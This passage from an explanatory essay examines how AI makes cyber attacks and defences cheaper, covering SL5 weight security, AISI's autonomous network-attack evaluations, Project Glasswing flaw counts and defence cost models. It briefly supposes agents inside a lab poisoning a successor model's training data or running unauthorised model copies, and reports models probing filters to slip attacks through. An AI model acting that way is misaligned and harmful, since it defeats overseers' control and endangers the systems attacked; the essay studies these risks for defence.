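The SL5 draft adds to the last of those pressures, because its accelerators and limits on outgoing data are new security-critical infrastructure. It also requires engineers to test and sign all code before it runs near the weights, which would slow the rewriting. A company whose competitors skipped this step would be under pressure to skip it too.

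One compromise would be to let agents rewrite much of the software inside the boundary but not alter the devices that enforce it. A hardware limit on outgoing data would still hold even if agents had rewritten every program behind it. But it would protect only the secrecy of large files. An agent could still poison the next model's training data or run an unauthorised copy of the present model inside the data centre, without sending any weights out.

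## Costs: what cheaper attack and cheaper defence do to the choice

One reason to guard the most capable AI models closely is that they can find and exploit flaws in other people's software. That ability weakens every defence that works by making an attack expensive. AI also lowers the cost of repairing software, proving it correct and dividing it into compartments, so a firm deciding where to spend has to consider both effects.

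### How much cheaper attack has become

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far a model can carry an attack by itself. According to The Decoder, one of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts inside the network with no passwords. It has to find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine through 32 steps until it controls the whole network. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours.

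AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first model to finish was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. It finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 in results that Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May, and 3 of 10 in AISI's later count.

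The test favours the attacker because nobody defends the simulated network and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The consultancy Booz Allen has run models against a defended network without giving them any supporting software. Only Claude Mythos reached the end, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

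Price matters as much as skill to attackers who have thousands of possible victims and don't need to break into any particular one. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for measuring the expected cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. On shorter hacking tasks, AISI found that an attempt cost about 10 dollars on average and always less than 60. The network test allowed twice as much computation, so 120 dollars is a reasonable guess for one attempt. Each success would then cost 200 dollars if 6 attempts in 10 succeed, and 400 if 3 in 10 do. A human expert paid 100 dollars an hour for 20 hours would cost 2,000. On these rough numbers, the model makes the attack 5 to 10 times cheaper, though the saving would be smaller if computation on the newest models is more expensive.

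Cheap attacks will probably spread beyond the customers of a few laboratories. In July 2026 AISI reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it did not predict that they would match Mythos Preview as quickly. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports Google's finding that at least one operation already turns newly released patches into working attacks without human involvement.

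### Project Glasswing: many flaws, few fixes

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that software makers could use its Mythos Preview model on their own code before attackers had a comparable one. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had helped it find in a previous version. Another flaw, in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website.

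Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its figures for serious flaws shrink at almost every stage:

| Stage, May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| They were real | 1,587 |
| They were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to the projects | 530 |
| The projects had fixed them | 75 |

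(Some of the 530 went to projects that had asked for reports before anyone checked them.)

Anthropic expected many more fixes, because projects usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of fixes for 629, about 12 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in May. The two percentages cover different severities, and many of the November reports were recent, but the figures don't suggest that maintainers are catching up.

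Outsiders are more sceptical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck could find only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public register. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low in severity. That is far worse than the 90 per cent accuracy Anthropic reported in May, though one project is a small sample. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge its claims. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

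Discoveries of security flaws have risen sharply, though Anthropic's share of them is uncertain. Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). But of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued across all software in 2026, only about 200 had reached the US government's list of those under attack. The list misses attacks nobody has noticed, but its small size suggests that break-ins do not rise in proportion to discoveries.

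### Three flawed layers at a hundredth of the price

Suppose an attacker has to get through three layers, and that finding and exploiting a flaw in each layer costs 100 units. The whole attack costs 300 units. If each step becomes 100 times cheaper, the whole attack costs 3 units.

| What the attacker faces | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Three flawed layers | 300 | 3 |
| Four flawed layers | 400 | 4 |
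| Two flawed layers and one step that AI makes no cheaper | 300 | 102 |
| A boundary with no exploitable flaw | Cannot get through | Cannot get through |

If the data behind the layers is worth 50 units to the attacker, three flawed layers used to deter him but no longer do. A fourth flawed layer raises his cost by only one unit. The firm would need 300 such layers to make the attack as expensive as before.

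The third row shows that an attack still costs more than the data is worth if one step requires someone to enter a building or steal a physical key. A firm can therefore get a lot of protection from one step that software cannot speed up, even if its other defences are weak.

Nobody can be certain that a boundary has no exploitable flaw. If careful work gives a boundary a 90 per cent chance of being sound, cheap attacks can raise the chance of a breach there to 10 per cent but no higher. The firm should then spend on raising that 90 per cent chance, for example by making the boundary simpler or proving more of it correct. Flawed layers can still help by setting off alarms, but they no longer deter attackers by being expensive to breach.

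### Shrinking the trusted base or limiting the damage

The security researcher Dino Dai Zovi argues that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, "your excess attack surface has also just become 10-100x more of a liability." He concludes that defenders should prioritize reducing attack surface and trusted bases.

More attack attempts don't multiply every program's risk equally. Suppose a forgotten program has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of letting an attacker in, and a popular one has a 5 per cent chance. With a hundred times as many equally good attempts, the forgotten program's risk rises about 95-fold, to 9.5 per cent, while the popular one's rises about 20-fold, to 99 per cent. The largest relative increase is in software that was safe because nobody had bothered to attack it. Dai Zovi's advice is strongest for such software, especially if the firm doesn't need it,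 because removing a program also removes all its undiscovered flaws.

Ryan Hurst argues in Unmitigated Risk that firms have always carried unnecessary privileges and oversized trusted bases, and could once plan to clean them up over five years, but that AI leaves them more like six months. He adds that a small trusted part is little use unless others can check that it is the part actually running, since an attacker could replace it with a lookalike.

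An incident in October 2026 supports him. A researcher showed that eMudhra, an Indian company that issues website certificates, had generated eight of its signing keys so badly that anyone could work them out from public information. According to Hackaday, the secret number behind one of them was 4. These keys had given no protection since April 2025, even though a signing key is about as small as a trusted part can be.

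Hurst's design for a certificate issuer has three separate compartments and produces a fresh attestation for every certificate. It also records its operations in a *transparency log*, a public record that the operator can only add to. Several independent witnesses sign the log, so the operator can't secretly change past entries or show different versions to different people. Hurst is building a product on this design, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

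Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) argues that the architecture around a flaw matters more than how fast a firm patches it. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for about a fifth of the web, wants firms to ask how far an attacker could get with one stolen identity or credential. When one of its engineers released a badly configured internal tool, the exposure stopped at that tool, whereas on a flat network it would have reached everything nearby. Cloudflare acknowledges that the architecture it describes consists almost entirely of its own products.

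Its case against relying on patches is still good. In November 2026 Google revealed that spies had been exploiting a flaw in VMware's vCenter since at least early September, more than two months before a fix existed. Even a firm that installed every patch within a minute of its release would have been exposed all that time.

But vCenter manages large numbers of virtual machines, so an attacker who controls it can bypass many of the boundaries between them. Another flaw that attackers were using that month was in Puppet, which firms use to configure whole fleets of computers. Both products have the same role as the shared administration server in the earlier network example. Suppose attacks become ten times as likely to succeed against each of that firm's 1,000 machines:

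| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing everything, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 20 segments, 20% chance of losing the shared server | 18% | 81% |
| 20 segments, 1% chance of losing the shared server | 1% | 8% |

(The percentage for the shared server is the chance that an attacker who takes one segment also takes the server. Cheaper attacks would probably raise that too.)

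Following Cloudflare's advice moves the firm from the first row to the second, and following Dai Zovi's moves it from the second to the third. When attacks were rare, segments alone made a large difference. Once attacks are common, attackers will keep testing whatever separates the segments, and most of the benefit depends on making that part small and sound.

Some of Cloudflare's layers are also flawed in the sense of the example. Cloudflare reports that a model facing one of its filters will probe it to find what it blocks, then rewrite the attack until it gets through. Cloudflare has more confidence in defining what valid requests look like and blocking everything else, which it says neutralises the models' advantage. That claim goes too far, because an attacker can put harmful content in a valid request, as the user did by giving the compiler the name of the billing file.

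### Faster repair

Defenders can also use AI to remove flaws. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and wrote patches for 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A task cost about $152 on average, and a patch took 45 minutes.

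Writing the patch was only a small part of the delay. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws already under attack, and the 45 minutes of writing is less than 0.1% of that. Most of the time goes on testing the patch and finding a moment to install it. Testing matters because a patch can fix the original flaw and quietly break something else, as some did when Cloudflare let an AI assistant write patches for its own code.

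Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. This could suit a firm with a good copy of its systems to test on. Other firms must choose between leaving a known flaw open and installing a patch they can't test well. Waiting has also become more dangerous, because attackers can use every published patch to find the flaw it fixes.

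Organisations fix flaws fastest when they find them in their own code. Anthropic says businesses used one of its publicly available models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects have less time, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Public bodies are struggling too. NIST has stopped trying to analyse every reported flaw in detail, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

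AI may help less with investigating alarms than with attacking. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared attacking and defending agents and found that extra reasoning alone does less for defensive investigations, which depend more on using tools carefully and finding the right records. If that holds, a firm should be wary of a design whose safety depends on noticing every intruder in time.

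### Memory-safe languages

Repairs fix flaws one at a time, but changing the programming language can prevent a whole class of them. Older languages such as C rely on the programmer to avoid the memory errors that CHERI is designed to catch. *Memory-safe languages* such as Rust and Java prevent most of these errors, either when the code compiles or when it runs. Infosecurity Magazine cites a review by Google's browser team in which about 70 per cent of serious flaws involved unsafe use of memory.

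Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, and Google reported in November 2025 that the share had dropped below 20 per cent. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone. This works because programmers make most of their mistakes in new code, and years of use and testing gradually remove flaws from old code.

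AI may weaken this reasoning. Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found had gone unnoticed for 10 to 15 years. If old code was safe partly because its remaining flaws were too expensive to find, it is now more dangerous. Firms may then have to rewrite or isolate old code they had planned to leave alone, starting with code that handles data from untrusted sources.

A safe language also adds its own software to the trusted base. In November 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw called Java4Shell in OpenJDK, the software that runs most Java programs. On some processors, OpenJDK decodes a common text format with machine code hand-tuned for speed. Hackaday explains that one kind of malformed input made this code write 62 bytes past the end of its memory. Java correctly rejected the input, but only after the write had happened. The researchers used the flaw to run their own code on a server, even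 though the Java programs running on OpenJDK contained no memory error.

Safe languages also don't prevent errors of logic. In the same month, attackers were exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH that, on some Linux systems, let them use any long enough password to log in to accounts that should not accept passwords. Privilege separation doesn't help when the code that controls logins accepts one it should reject.

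### Proofs written with AI

Proof can exclude both kinds of error if the specification is right, but the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. AI is well suited to reducing this labour because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, however convincing they look. A model can therefore fail many times without doing harm, and users need to trust only the checker and the specification.

In 2025 a team including researchers from Microsoft described AutoVerus, which uses language models to prove that Rust programs meet their specifications. It produced correct proofs for more than 90 per cent of 150 tasks, and solved over half of them in less than 30 seconds each. The tasks were small programs whose specifications people had already written. A kernel, whose parts depend on one another, is much harder to prove correct.

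By a rough estimate, proving the whole of Linux at seL4's rate would take 18,000 person-years. If AI cut that labour a hundredfold, a group of large companies could afford the remaining 180. But somebody would first have to specify what 26 million lines of code should do, and a model can't work that out by trial and error, because no checker can determine what people want. Cheaper proof therefore makes a small trusted base more attractive, since a smaller base has less behaviour to specify.

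### Permissions that nobody had time to write

Labour is also one of the main reasons so few programs have compartments. In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that AI could do much of this work. His example is SELinux, a set of tools that control in detail what each program on a Linux machine may do. It is so tedious to configure that few people outside the military use it. An administrator might have to write 100 lines of rules for one script, run the script, see what fails and work out which permission is missing. An AI system could do this quickly for every program a firm runs.

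A model might also do better than older tools that only record what a program does during a test, because it could read the source code and notice things the program needs that the test never triggered. There is some evidence that models can already help with such work. When AISI had several models attack a copy of its own cloud systems, all of them found problems worth fixing.

One commenter replied that good access management means not only listing what people need for their present jobs, but also working out how they could do those jobs with less access and persuading them to change their habits. Staff may resist, especially at a company in a hurry, whose employees can easily leave for a competitor. The commenter thought people would give up their own access willingly if asking an AI system to do a task were quicker than doing it by hand.

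Another commenter warned that an AI system with wide powers over permissions itself becomes an attractive target. An attacker who misled it could gain access, hide the evidence and have honest employees locked out. The danger depends on when the system acts. If it writes rules in advance, and a person or a simple program checks them before ordinary software enforces them, an attacker has little chance to influence the system later. If it approves each request as it arrives, it becomes part of the trusted base and reads text that attackers may have written.

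### Why old designs stay in use

New software should benefit most from these changes. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects AI tools to find and fix flaws during development, before attackers see the code. He also expects more programs written for a single user or firm, which attackers can't easily obtain and study. But he points out that some older software has no security team or can't be patched.

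Owners keep such systems because they still work. Microsoft has extended free updates for Windows 10 to October 2027, and in November 2026 SonicWall had to urge customers to stop using an old generation of its firewalls at the edge of their networks. Certification adds to the delay, since changing an approved medical or industrial device may require a new approval. Infosecurity Magazine mentions devices whose first approval took two years. There is good reason for these rules, since a hasty change to an infusion pump can also kill someone.

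The people who could fix a design often don't bear the losses when it fails. Suppose a supplier could redesign a product for 10 million dollars and save its customers 50 million in losses from attacks. If the supplier bears only 2 million of those losses itself, through compensation and lost sales, it will save money by leaving the product as it is. *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, makes a similar argument about AI developers' incentives to prevent misuse. It proposes that the US government pay for automated rewriting of critical software.

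The European Union has tried to change suppliers' incentives with its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold there. Tux Machines' *Security Leftovers* (2026) quotes the Open Source Security Foundation on a 2025 survey in which 62 per cent of respondents knew little or nothing about the law. The foundation found no real improvement a year later.

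Mark Miller and his co-authors, who proposed removing access at every scale, think secure systems have to grow alongside insecure ones and compete with them until the insecure ones are no longer needed. Personal computers did this with mainframes. They also compare the process to earthquake codes that require owners to strengthen a building when they renovate it, not to demolish it immediately.

Miller and his co-authors also explain why the change has been slow. A small company can neglect security because attackers prefer larger targets, and by the time it is large, it can afford to manage its flaws without removing them. Cheaper attacks should make being small much less of a protection, since an attacker who pays a few hundred dollars per success can afford to attack small companies too. That would give new companies a reason to start with a sound design. But the co-authors fear that frightened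 organisations will spend more on the methods they already know, because those count as best practice even when they don't work.
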